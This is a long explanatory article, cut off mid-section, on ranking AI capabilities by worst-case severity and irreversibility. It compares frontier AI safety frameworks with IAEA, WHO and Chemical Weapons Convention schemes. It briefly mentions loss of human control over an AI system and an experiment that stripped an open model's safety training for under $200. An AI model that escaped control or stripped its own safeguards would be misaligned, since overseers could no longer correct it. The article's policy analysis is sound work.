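# Ranking AI capabilities by the severity and irreversibility of the worst harm they could enable

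## What it means to rank AI capabilities by their worst-case harm

Ranking AI capabilities by worst-case harm is a way to decide which ones should carry the strictest safety duties. The capabilities whose worst outcomes could be the most severe and permanent rank highest. The capability to guide a novice through making a contagious pathogen therefore ranks above the capability to write convincing scam emails, although AI-assisted fraud is common and no AI-assisted epidemic is on record. Other methods rank capabilities by the likelihood of harm, by its likelihood and size together, or by the capability's value to those who sell it, and each can produce a different order from the same facts.

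### Capability tiers and who uses them

A capability tier is a group of AI capabilities that carry the same duties. A developer whose model enters a tier may have to guard the model's files more closely, test it for longer, restrict who can use it, or stop. A model enters a tier when it reaches a capability threshold, which is a described or measured level of ability. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the industry body Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens.

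AI companies are the most active users of tiers. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Most have since based those thresholds on capabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum explains as a compromise between using computing power and using risk. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, since a small model can be harmful and a large one benign. Risk matters most, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the resulting definitions as largely qualitative, capability-based or both.

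The European Union's AI Act also uses tiers. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* lists four: banned practices such as social scoring, high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, uses that require only disclosure, and everything else. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the Act does not define the boundaries between these tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm, so a tier system can exist without a stated rule for placing one entry above another.

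*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a more explicit rule. It sorts AI systems into three tiers that govern who may obtain them, and scores each system on four axes, none of which is a probability: capability, autonomy, the domain where people use it, and its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Each system goes in the highest tier that any one axis indicates, so a mild score on one axis cannot offset a grave score on another. The paper includes the domain axis because the same capability has "different worst-case consequences in different domains".

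Treaty authors are the third group. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier proposals for a global cap on computing power, a conditional AI safety treaty and an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. A cap is about the simplest kind of tier, a single threshold with duties above it. A treaty that set different rules for different capabilities would need something closer to a schedule, which is an attached list whose entries carry set duties. The parties can change a schedule by a simpler procedure than the treaty itself.

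A schedule is attractive for AI because the technology changes faster than states can renegotiate treaties. But the easier a list is to change, the more it needs a rule for what goes on it and in what order. Without one, states must renegotiate the original agreement with every new entry, and each can demand that a rival's strongest capability go to the top and its own to the bottom. States will also find it hard to agree on the rule. Goldberg, introducing an interview with the UN Foundation's Renata Dwan in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, describes governments as divided over what makes AI dangerous, most sharply between richer and poorer countries. Governments would still disagree about this with a ranking rule, but they could argue about it once, when setting the rule, instead of over each entry.

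As of late November 2026, no AI treaty with such a schedule is known to be in force. The obvious candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (Portfolio, 2026). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. Even in force, the convention would not supply a ranked list. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it principles-based and technology-neutral, and under Article 1 each party grades its own measures by the "severity and probability" of adverse impacts.

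Other agreements resemble a schedule even less. The agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, signed by states in Shanghai in July 2026, takes effect on 26 November, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* on the Russian site Клерк.ру. The article lists the organization's tasks as exchanging know-how, aligning national strategies and running joint projects. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended that month with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding limits, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

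### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

Severity is the size of a harm if it happens, counted in deaths, injuries or money. It does not measure how likely the harm is. A harm threshold is a stated number of deaths or amount of damage above which a harm counts as severe or catastrophic.

Severity is harder to compare when harms differ in kind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a five-level severity scale with anchors in ten categories, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The lowest level covers minor injuries, direct financial losses under $10,000, and slight irregularities in a democratic process. Someone had to judge that these belong on the same level, because no measurement could have settled it. A ranking that counts only deaths avoids this problem but ignores all other harms.

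Likelihood is the probability that a harm happens within a stated period or amount of activity. Older industries set limits on it with some confidence. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

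Expected harm combines the two. If a capability could lead to several outcomes, with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on and sizes *h₁*, *h₂* and so on, then

expected harm = *p₁h₁* + *p₂h₂* + …

Worst-case harm is the largest harm *h* for which someone can describe a credible causal path from the capability to that harm. A threat model is a step-by-step description of such a path, including who or what could cause the harm and how. Probability affects worst-case harm only in judging whether a path is credible, whereas expected harm weights every possible harm by its probability.

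Koessler and colleagues give the illustrative rule that an AI system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do X dollars' worth of damage. A ranking by worst-case harm considers the amount of damage, X, and ignores the change in probability, Y. Some company frameworks already come close to this, perhaps more because the companies lack numbers than because they believe in the approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one whose highest tier refers to a biological threat that could cause millions of deaths. That framework scored zero on the criterion that a company should express its risk tolerance as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability.

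### Three senses of irreversible

Irreversibility is the degree to which people cannot stop, repair or undo a harm once it has begun. Writers on AI risk use the word in at least three senses, and the harm a capability enables can be irreversible in one sense but not the others.

In the plainest sense, irreversible harm is permanent loss. Nobody can restore the dead, but an insurer can repay stolen money and an engineer can rebuild a substation. Severity scales often implicitly include reversibility. In the study of 272 experts, for example, the lowest level of environmental damage runs from no damage to "minor, reversible damage". Anyone who adds irreversibility as a separate criterion to such a scale counts it twice.

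A runaway process is a harm that keeps growing after its cause has ended. The deaths from a chlorine leak are permanent, but the gas disperses and the killing stops. If each person infected with a contagious pathogen infects two others, however, ten initial cases lead to 10,240 new ones in the tenth round of infection, whatever has happened to the person who released it. Whether a process runs away depends partly on defenses, since an outbreak dies out if vaccines or isolation keep the average below one new infection per case. Loss of control over an AI system, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify or shut it down and cannot feasibly regain that ability, would be irreversible in this sense even before the system had killed anyone.

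The third case is a means of harm that cannot be recalled, and published model weights are the standard example. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor use, cut off an abuser, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain observe that the developer can do none of these things to a copy that a stranger has downloaded. Safeguards built into the weights do not make up for this, because they can be removed. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The stranger can then alter the model further and pass it on, so regulators can learn little about the altered versions from a safety test of the original.

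Being unable to recall published model weights is not itself a harm. The weights of a model that can only tutor schoolchildren are just as impossible to recall, and Toh and Jain recommend open weights for their lowest tier. But publication fixes the conditions under which later harms will occur. If someone discovers a dangerous use two years later, the developer can no longer reverse the decision to publish, so a developer who is still unsure has a reason to wait.

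These senses of "irreversible" call for different duties. When a loss is permanent, preventing it matters more than compensating for it. When a process is running away, the time between the first sign of trouble and the point where intervention fails matters most. When the means of causing harm cannot be recalled, nearly everything depends on the decision to release them. If a tier is labelled only "irreversible harm", readers cannot tell which of these duties its author had in mind.

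### One invented example and four orders

Suppose that a regulator has to rank three capabilities. All the figures below are invented, and each capability has only one possible harm.

| Capability | Chance of the harm in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Commercial value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 | $3 billion |
| B | 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | $0.5 billion |
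| C | 90% | 300 | 270 | $8 billion |

The capabilities rank A, B, C by severity and C, B, A by likelihood. B ranks first by expected harm, with 1,000 deaths a year, followed by C with 270 and A with 10. The order by commercial value is C, A, B, and a regulator who wanted to restrict the least valuable capability first would reverse it to B, A, C.

A leads on expected harm only if its yearly probability *p* satisfies 10,000,000 × *p* > 1,000, which means *p* must exceed one in 10,000. The invented estimate, one in a million, is a hundred times lower. An error of that size would be remarkable for an aircraft part with millions of flight-hours behind it, but not for an AI capability. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reasons: there is no historical record, the failures may be of kinds nobody has seen, and the interaction between a model and the society around it is difficult to model. An expert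 who says "one in a million" about an unprecedented event may be unable to rule out one in 10,000. A's rank by expected harm therefore depends on a probability nobody knows. Its rank by severity would stay the same even if the death toll estimate were badly wrong, since A would still come first with 10,000 deaths instead of 10 million.

This is a good argument for looking at severity when probabilities are guesses, but a poor one for ignoring probabilities that are known. Suppose the regulator can afford one programme, which would halve the chance of one of the three harms. It would prevent five expected deaths a year if used on A and 500 if used on B. If the figures in the table are right, following the severity order therefore results in 495 more expected deaths a year. But if A's true chance is one in 1,000, the programme for A would prevent 5,000 expected deaths a year, and the severity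 order is the right one. The choice between the methods therefore depends on how far the regulator trusts the probabilities in the table.

Irreversibility also affects the expected number of deaths. Suppose the developer of B can withdraw it after a year, while someone has published A as open weights. B then accounts for 1,000 expected deaths in total. A adds ten every year for as long as copies circulate and the danger lasts, so it would take a century to match B. This slow accumulation does not by itself justify putting A first. Irreversibility would matter more if the harm could spread. If C's harm could, 300 would be only the toll at the time of counting, and C might belong beside A.

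### The strict and the moderate form

Severity-first ranking orders capabilities by worst-case harm and uses likelihood only to exclude implausible harms or break ties. How many harms it excludes depends on how one reads "credible" in the definition of worst-case harm.

The strict form has no plausibility requirement, so any harm counts at its full size if someone can describe a path to it that does not contradict known facts. This prevents anyone from lowering a capability's rank by producing a low estimate of likelihood, a real concern because Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to make their estimates artificially low. But the strict form has trouble ranking anything. If B had a second possible outcome, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10 million deaths, it would tie with A, though its expected harm would rise by only a hundredth of a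 death a year. Most general abilities can be linked to an extreme harm in this way. For example, a system that writes persuasively could in principle talk a head of state into a nuclear war. With enough imagination, every capability reaches the top tier, and likelihood, which was supposed only to break ties, determines most of the ranking.

The moderate form adds a plausibility requirement, a minimum of evidence for the causal path before the severity of a harm counts. The evidence might be a precedent, a laboratory result for each step, or a threat model that independent specialists have tried and failed to refute. This requirement keeps the persuasive writer out of the top tier, but it also means the ranking can change abruptly. If one step on the path to A's 10 million deaths is still conjecture, a strict enough requirement removes A from the ranking and leaves B and C. If an experiment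 then demonstrates that step, A moves to first place. Under expected harm, the same experiment would raise A's probability and perhaps move it up one place. Because evidence affects the moderate form's ranking only once it reaches the required minimum, people who disagree about A will argue over where the minimum lies and who has to meet it.

Few official schemes rank AI risks by worst-case harm alone. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, sorts AI risks by potential consequences, meaning reach, duration and reversibility, and separately by urgency. Urgency depends partly on harm that is already occurring, so a potential catastrophe with no past incidents tends to be rated less urgent, though fast spread or a short time for intervention can offset this. The organisation sets no numerical threshold on either dimension and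 concedes that the likelihood of catastrophic AI risks remains uncertain, but it still asks for safeguards before deployment where consequences would be both urgent and hard to reverse.

Whether severity-first ranking works in practice depends partly on how it handles harms of very low or unknown probability, a problem that isn't specific to AI. An estimate of one in a million differs from having no estimate at all, and decision theorists have proposed separate rules for the second case. A plausibility requirement that treats the two cases alike will either admit every unexamined fear or dismiss every danger that nobody has studied yet.

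The other is whether anyone can judge severity before a capability exists. Developers can measure computing power before they train a model, but Toh and Jain call it a coarse indicator whose link to capability changes as training methods improve. They would trust direct evaluations of dangerous capabilities most, but these require a finished model. By then the developer has paid for training, and the model may already be at risk of theft. A tier meant to apply earlier has to rely on a threat model, so the 10 million deaths in A's row would be a forecast.

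## How radioactive sources, pathogens and chemical weapons are ranked

Regulators ranked other hazards by their possible harm long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ranks radioactive sources mainly by the injury they could cause if nobody controlled them. The World Health Organization (WHO) sorted pathogens into fixed groups until 2020, when it concluded that the groups were misleading laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals in three schedules, and a chemical's placement depends on its usefulness to industry as well as its toxicity. In all three cases, regulators could study most of the hazards before ranking them.

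### The IAEA's five categories of radioactive source

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat tumours, and factories use them in gauges and to inspect metal parts. Most are sealed capsules. The IAEA's 2005 safety guide, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, sorts them into five categories, with the most dangerous in Category 1. National regulators can use the categories to decide how strictly to license, guard and inspect a source. An IAEA code of conduct recommends that states keep a register of at least their Category 1 and 2 sources, and that an exporting state notify the importing state before shipping one.

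The IAEA ranks a radioactive source by comparing its activity, *A*, with the D-value of its material. Activity is the number of atoms that decay each second, and one terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion decays a second. The D-value is the activity that could cause severe injury if the source were not under control. Activity alone is a poor guide to danger because materials differ in the radiation they emit and in what they do inside the body. The D-value of cobalt-60 is 0.03 TBq, while that of tritium, a form of hydrogen that emits very weak radiation, is 2,000 TBq.

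The IAEA based D-values on injuries called severe deterministic effects. A deterministic effect generally appears only above a threshold dose and gets worse as the dose rises. The IAEA calls it severe if it kills, threatens life or leaves a permanent injury that reduces quality of life, so reddened skin does not count. The IAEA then set dose limits in grays, a unit of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The limits include 1 gray to the bone marrow and 5 grays to the thyroid, each over two days.

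The last step was to calculate how much of each material would deliver such a dose in a few fixed situations. In one set of situations, someone carries the unshielded source in the hand for an hour or in a pocket for ten hours, or spends days to weeks in a room with it. In the other, a fire, an explosion or a person disperses the material, and people breathe it in, swallow it or get it on their skin. The D-value is the lower of the activities required in the two sets.

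The IAEA's definition of severe tissue damage already accounts for reversibility. A dose of 25 grays kills tissue, but the IAEA counts the damage as severe only if that dose reaches 2 centimetres deep in most parts of the body, or 1 centimetre in the hand. It relied on evidence from a radiation accident at Lilo, in Georgia, which indicated that doctors can treat shallower damage, in a thigh for example, without lasting loss of quality of life.

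Dividing a source's activity by the D-value gives the ratio *A/D*, which puts all sources on one scale.

| Category | *A/D* | Typical sources | Danger of being near the unshielded source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Teletherapy machines, sterilisation irradiators | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Industrial radiography sources | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
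| 3 | 1 to 10 | High-activity industrial gauges | Possibly but not probably fatal within days to weeks |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Bone densitometers, static eliminators | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | X-ray fluorescence devices | No permanent injury |

Regulators can also add the ratios of sources stored together. If a store holds a caesium source with a ratio of 0.6 and a cobalt source with a ratio of 0.7, each belongs in Category 4 by itself, but their ratios add up to 1.3, so the regulator may treat the store as Category 3.

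Even with good measurements, experts had to agree on some of the boundaries, including where the top tier begins. The boundary at 1 follows from the definition of the D-value, and the boundary at 10 is where a source can give a life-threatening dose in a relatively short time. The IAEA added the boundary at 1,000 because some very powerful sources, such as generators that run on the heat of radioactive decay, would otherwise have shared a category with much weaker hospital sources. It based that boundary and the one at 0.01 on operating experience, past accidents and professional judgement.

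The ratio measures severity and assumes that control has already failed, so likelihood plays no part in it. The IAEA considers likelihood when it adjusts the result, and this can change a source's category. It puts all decay-heat generators in Category 1, including those with ratios below 1,000, partly because they often stand unsupervised in remote places. Radiography sources containing ytterbium-169 have ratios in the range for Category 3 or 4, but the IAEA puts them in Category 2 because industrial radiography has had a relatively large number of accidents. An adjustment can also lower a source's category. A typical americium-beryllium source for surveying boreholes has a ratio of 12, which is in the range for Category 2, but the IAEA recommends Category 3.

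The IAEA's D-value does not count cancers that appear years later, on the grounds that sources in higher categories generally bring a higher cancer risk anyway and that acute injuries would overshadow that risk in the short term. The IAEA also left out clean-up costs, because they vary between countries, and wider social and economic damage, because nobody had developed a method for comparing it internationally. It warns that the categories may not suit decisions about waste disposal, where the time a material stays radioactive matters more.

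### The Goiânia source

Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved and left a caesium-137 teletherapy machine behind without telling the licensing authority. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), two people later removed the source assembly, thinking it might have scrap value, and broke the capsule open at home. A junkyard owner bought the remains and noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look, and several families received fragments the size of rice grains. After five days several people were ill, and one of them linked the illnesses to the capsule and took what was left of it to the public health department.

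The source had an activity of 50.9 TBq, and the D-value of caesium-137 is 0.1 TBq. Its ratio was therefore

*A/D* = 50.9 ÷ 0.1 = 509

The D-value has only one significant figure, so the ratio is roughly 500. That is well inside Category 2, since a caesium source needs 100 TBq to reach Category 1 by its ratio. Yet the IAEA's 2005 guide puts teletherapy sources in Category 1, including caesium sources with ratios between 190 and 560. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Categories of radiation sources* also lists teletherapy as a typical Category 1 use. The category system did not yet exist in 1987.

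Four people in Goiânia died within four weeks of entering hospital. Their estimated doses ran from 4.5 grays to more than 6, several times the 1 gray to the bone marrow that the IAEA uses in setting D-values. Two other patients with similar doses survived. The deaths fit the description of Category 2 fairly well. A source in that category could kill someone who is close to it for hours to days, and people in Goiânia had kept the powder at home, put it on their skin and eaten with contaminated hands.

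The *A/D* ratio could not have predicted the four deaths in Goiânia. It measures how badly a source can injure someone who comes close to it, but the number of people who come close depends on where the source ends up and how soon anybody recognises it. Category 1 also has no upper limit, so a typical caesium irradiator for sterilising goods, with a ratio of about 1.1 million, shares the category with a machine like the one in Goiânia. Even if a Category 1 source disperses, the IAEA expects little or no risk of immediate health effects beyond a few hundred metres, so the category refers to much smaller harm than the top tier of an AI framework that refers to millions of deaths.

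The ranking omits much of the damage in Goiânia. The authorities monitored about 112,000 people and found 249 with caesium on or in their bodies. They found significant contamination in 85 houses, evacuated 200 people, demolished seven houses and stored 3,500 cubic metres of waste. The IAEA attributes this volume to the strict limits on remaining radiation that officials chose under strong political and public pressure. Clean-up costs for the same source could therefore differ greatly between two cities, which is a reason to keep clean-up out of an international ranking. But without it, the ranking does not reflect how long the harm lasts. Caesium-137 loses half its activity about every 30 years, so the Goiânia source would need some 270 years to decay from a ratio of 509 to a ratio of 1.

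### Pathogen risk groups and the WHO's change of method

Laboratories have long sorted microbes into four risk groups. A University of Illinois table compares the definitions used by the US National Institutes of Health with those in the third edition of the WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* (2004). Group 1 microbes are unlikely to cause disease. The WHO defines group 2 microbes as those that can cause disease but are unlikely to be a serious hazard. In its definitions, microbes in groups 3 and 4 usually cause serious disease, but group 3 microbes do not ordinarily spread from one person to another, while group 4 microbes spread readily.

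These definitions also cover treatment. Effective treatment and preventive measures exist for groups 2 and 3 but usually not for group 4. For example, most national lists put the plague bacterium in group 3 and the Ebola virus in group 4. Untreated plague of the lungs kills nearly everyone who has it, so severity alone would not place it below Ebola, but early antibiotics can cure it.

The availability of treatment therefore serves as a measure of how reversible a pathogen's harm is. A drug can let patients recover from an illness that would otherwise cause permanent harm, and a vaccine can stop an outbreak from growing out of control. Because treatment counts, a pathogen's group also depends on the state of medicine. A new drug can justify moving a microbe to a lower group, and resistance to an old drug can justify moving it to a higher one, although neither changes how severe the untreated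 disease is. Radioactive sources have no close equivalent, since no treatment changes a source's activity.

The WHO published the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in December 2020. In *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021), the biosafety office at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona says the new edition drops both risk groups and biosafety levels, the matching grades of laboratory containment. In the foreword, the WHO calls the old classification a logical starting point but says it had led people to believe that a microbe's risk group directly determined the level of laboratory it needed.

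The WHO objects that a microbe's properties determine only part of the risk. A vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. The risk also depends on what they do with it and how competent they are. The WHO noted when announcing the new edition that molecular tests such as PCR have widely replaced growing microbes for diagnosis, which is far riskier. A fixed risk group cannot reflect that change because the microbe is the same in both procedures.

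The fourth edition defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of an incident and the severity of the resulting harm. A laboratory has to consider how the microbe spreads, how many organisms it takes to infect someone, how severe the infection is, what work the staff will do and how competent they are to do it. Treatment is still a factor, but it now depends on whether effective drugs or preventive measures are available locally, so the same microbe can be more dangerous in a town without the drug. Research on a microbe that is absent from the surrounding population also carries more risk than the same work where the disease is already common.

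For routine laboratory work, this is largely a good argument against ranking by severity. But the WHO could bring in likelihood because laboratory accidents happen often enough to study. A review of recent laboratory infections found that human factors, such as missing protective equipment, needlestick injuries and poor training, caused most of them, while failures of engineered safeguards caused fewer. With such evidence, a laboratory can judge whether a particular procedure with a particular team is likely to go wrong.

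The WHO also kept tiers of requirements. Every laboratory must meet the core requirements, riskier work may need heightened control measures, and the most dangerous work needs maximum containment. According to the manual, maximum containment is especially needed for certain work where an exposure or release could be catastrophic, so severity still has a special role in the top tier. A laboratory's tier now depends on an assessment of its own work, whereas before the laboratory could look up the microbe on a list.

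The WHO accepts that this flexibility may lead assessments and the resulting safeguards to vary considerably between laboratories and countries. It wanted laboratories with little money to be able to work safely without paying for protection they do not need, and variation helps with that. Variation would be a bigger problem in a treaty between rivals, because each state would have a reason to assess its own work leniently. An outsider could check a state's work against a fixed list, although such a list is cruder.

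### The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a fixed list. Its *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has three schedules and guidelines for deciding what belongs in each. The schedules cover toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them.

| Consideration | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
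|---|---|---|---|
| History as a weapon | Developed, produced, stockpiled or used | Not listed | Produced, stockpiled or used |
| Toxicity and other properties | "Would" enable use as a weapon | "Could" enable it | "Might" enable it |
| Role as a precursor | Used in the final single step to a Schedule 1 chemical | Used in a final-stage reaction, or important for making certain Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals | Important for making certain Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals |
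| Permitted uses | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

The guidelines don't set a lethal dose at which a chemical moves to a stricter schedule. For all three schedules, they refer to "such lethal or incapacitating toxicity as well as other properties", and the wording then changes only from "would" to "could" to "might". States have to take the considerations into account, but they have no formula for weighing one against another. Toxicity matters most in deciding whether a chemical is a candidate for the schedules, and in placing a poison with no peaceful use in Schedule 1. If industry needs the chemical, commercial use can determine its schedule.

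Phosgene caused most of the deaths from gas in the First World War, so a ranking by past casualties would put it at or near the top. Its use as a weapon meets the first consideration for Schedule 1, but manufacturers also use it in large quantities to make plastics, and it is in Schedule 3. Several nerve agents that have killed far fewer people are in Schedule 1, partly because they are more toxic and partly because industry has little or no use for them.

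Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, although German forces released it at Ypres in 1915, in the first large-scale lethal gas attack of the First World War. It seems to fit the guidelines for Schedule 3, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in large commercial quantities. The most likely reason for leaving it out is that water companies and chemical plants use so much chlorine that declaring and inspecting it all would take enormous effort and reveal little about weapons.

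The OPCW annex states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons. The convention separately prohibits any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, so an attack with chlorine is as illegal as one with a nerve agent. The schedules mainly rank chemicals by how closely states should monitor them in peacetime, and that ranking can legitimately take the burden of monitoring into account. Strict rules cause little disruption when a chemical has almost no lawful use. For example, the WTO's *International export regulations and control* explains that states may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties to the convention. Applying the same rule to a basic industrial ingredient would disrupt trade.

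If an AI list copied the schedules without the general prohibition, a capability with great commercial value could end up in a low tier, or off the list, with nothing else to restrict its harmful use. The guidelines also barely cover irreversibility. They do not mention antidotes or how long a chemical persists, although states could consider persistence under "other properties".

The Novichok nerve agents show how a chemical gets added to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Soviet scientists developed them late in the Cold War, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, disclosed its existence in the early 1990s. The families of chemicals in Schedule 1 did not cover them. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after exposure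 to the same type of poison. In November 2019 the parties to the convention agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules, and it took effect in June 2020.

The guidelines for Schedule 1 gave states grounds to list the Novichok agents before the attack in Salisbury, provided they had enough information about the agents, but states listed them only afterward. A chemical can qualify if its structure is closely related to that of a listed chemical and it "has, or can be expected to have, comparable properties". It can also qualify because of its own toxicity, or because someone developed it as a weapon, even if nobody has used it.

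A single entry in the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex can cover a large family of chemicals. Where an entry lists interchangeable molecular parts, it covers every combination of them, so a weapon-maker cannot avoid the list by swapping one listed part for another. The 2024 edition of the OPCW's reference book on declared chemicals includes 84 Schedule 1 chemicals newly added to the annex, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the convention. AI capabilities have no structure that would let a treaty define a group of related capabilities as precisely.

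### What made severity measurable, and what AI lacks

The IAEA's ranking works because a radioactive source's activity can be measured and changes predictably. The activity of a sealed caesium source can only fall, so its category will never become too low as it ages. But an AI model's abilities can grow after a regulator has classified it, because users can connect it to new tools, train it further or find better ways to instruct it.

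Measurements of a hazard are of little use unless they can be linked to injury. Doctors and physicists know roughly what 1 gray does to bone marrow, and microbiologists can estimate how many organisms it takes to infect half the people exposed. Regulators can use these figures to estimate the harm from a source or specimen that has never hurt anyone. AI evaluators can report that one model answers more virology questions correctly than another, but they have no established curve for converting that difference into a number of infections.

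Past casualties helped to rank radioactive sources and chemical weapons. The IAEA used accidents to set category boundaries and to decide which injuries doctors could repair, and dose data allowed it to reason from small accidents to larger sources. Armies had shown what phosgene and chlorine do long before anyone drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI's record so far is of common harms such as fraud, and it is much less clear that we can learn anything about an AI-assisted epidemic from even many cases of AI-assisted fraud.

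Regulators could still borrow the reasoning behind the D-value. The IAEA chose an injury, described a few situations in which control of a source had failed, and asked how much radioactivity would be enough to cause that injury. An AI regulator could choose a harm and a situation, then ask what capabilities a model would need to enable that harm. Keeping the list of situations short would be difficult, because a radioactive source can injure people only if it is near them or disperses and reaches them, whereas a model can help someone on another continent and contribute to harm through many different people and machines.

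When laboratories have no data on a microbe, the WHO advises them to treat every specimen from an unexplained outbreak as potentially infectious while they gather the patient's medical data, the death rate, the suspected route of transmission and the specimen's place of origin. A regulator could be equally cautious about a new AI capability. But laboratories relax their precautions based largely on information from people who are already ill, and an AI regulator would be trying to act before there were any victims.

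## OpenAI's and Meta's test for severe and irremediable harm

OpenAI and Meta each use a written test to decide which AI capabilities need their strictest safeguards. Both companies wrote their tests for harms larger than any AI has caused so far. A risk must meet several criteria, including the size of the worst harm. In 2026 OpenAI put a model, Astra, in its top tier for the first time. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without a person guiding each step.

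### The criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), sets out the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability becomes a "tracked category" if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI then tests for the capability before each major release and prepares safeguards. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet every criterion can become "research categories", for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests.

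OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed OpenAI's criteria. Meta has since revised that document and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which has four criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of policies by the Forum's members, lists four features of the risks that such policies suit best.

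| | OpenAI | Meta | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal path | Someone can identify a path from advanced AI to severe harm | Same, with at least one scenario that Meta can simulate | A credible path, even if the harm is unlikely |
| Measurement | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | Part of the requirement above | No separate feature |
| Size | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars |
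| Novelty | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that actor with tools from about 2021 | Impossible on those terms without general-purpose AI | More dangerous than existing tools |
| Timing and repair | Felt immediately, or inevitable for lack of a feasible remedy | Same | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible |

OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is about ten times the Frontier Model Forum's, and it is also high relative to OpenAI's own threshold for casualties. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, one death or grave injury counts as much as $100 million of damage. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, calls an event catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. If "tens of billions" means at least £20 billion, that is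 £20 million per death. A cyberattack that injures no one must therefore cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage before OpenAI counts it as severe. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

Neither company's criteria include a minimum probability. The Frontier Model Forum states that an unlikely risk can still be credible, and that some risks are potentially catastrophic enough to justify including low-probability scenarios. It also warns developers against being too speculative, but it has no rule for where speculation begins.

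OpenAI's plausibility criterion would exclude little by itself, for the same reason that strict severity-first ranking excludes little. The measurability criterion excludes more, because OpenAI does not track a capability if nobody can build a test that tracks the harm, however bad that harm could be. Meta similarly includes only scenarios that it can simulate. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance could therefore qualify if there were a good test for the capability behind it, while one with a one-in-a-hundred chance could be excluded for lack of a test. Any policy that depends on test results needs a measurability requirement for practical reasons, but measurability is a poor substitute for evidence about how likely the harm is.

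### Sudden harm, or harm without a remedy

A harm meets the last criterion if it is sudden or has no feasible remedy. A sudden harm therefore qualifies even if people can repair the damage afterwards, and the criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and remediable.

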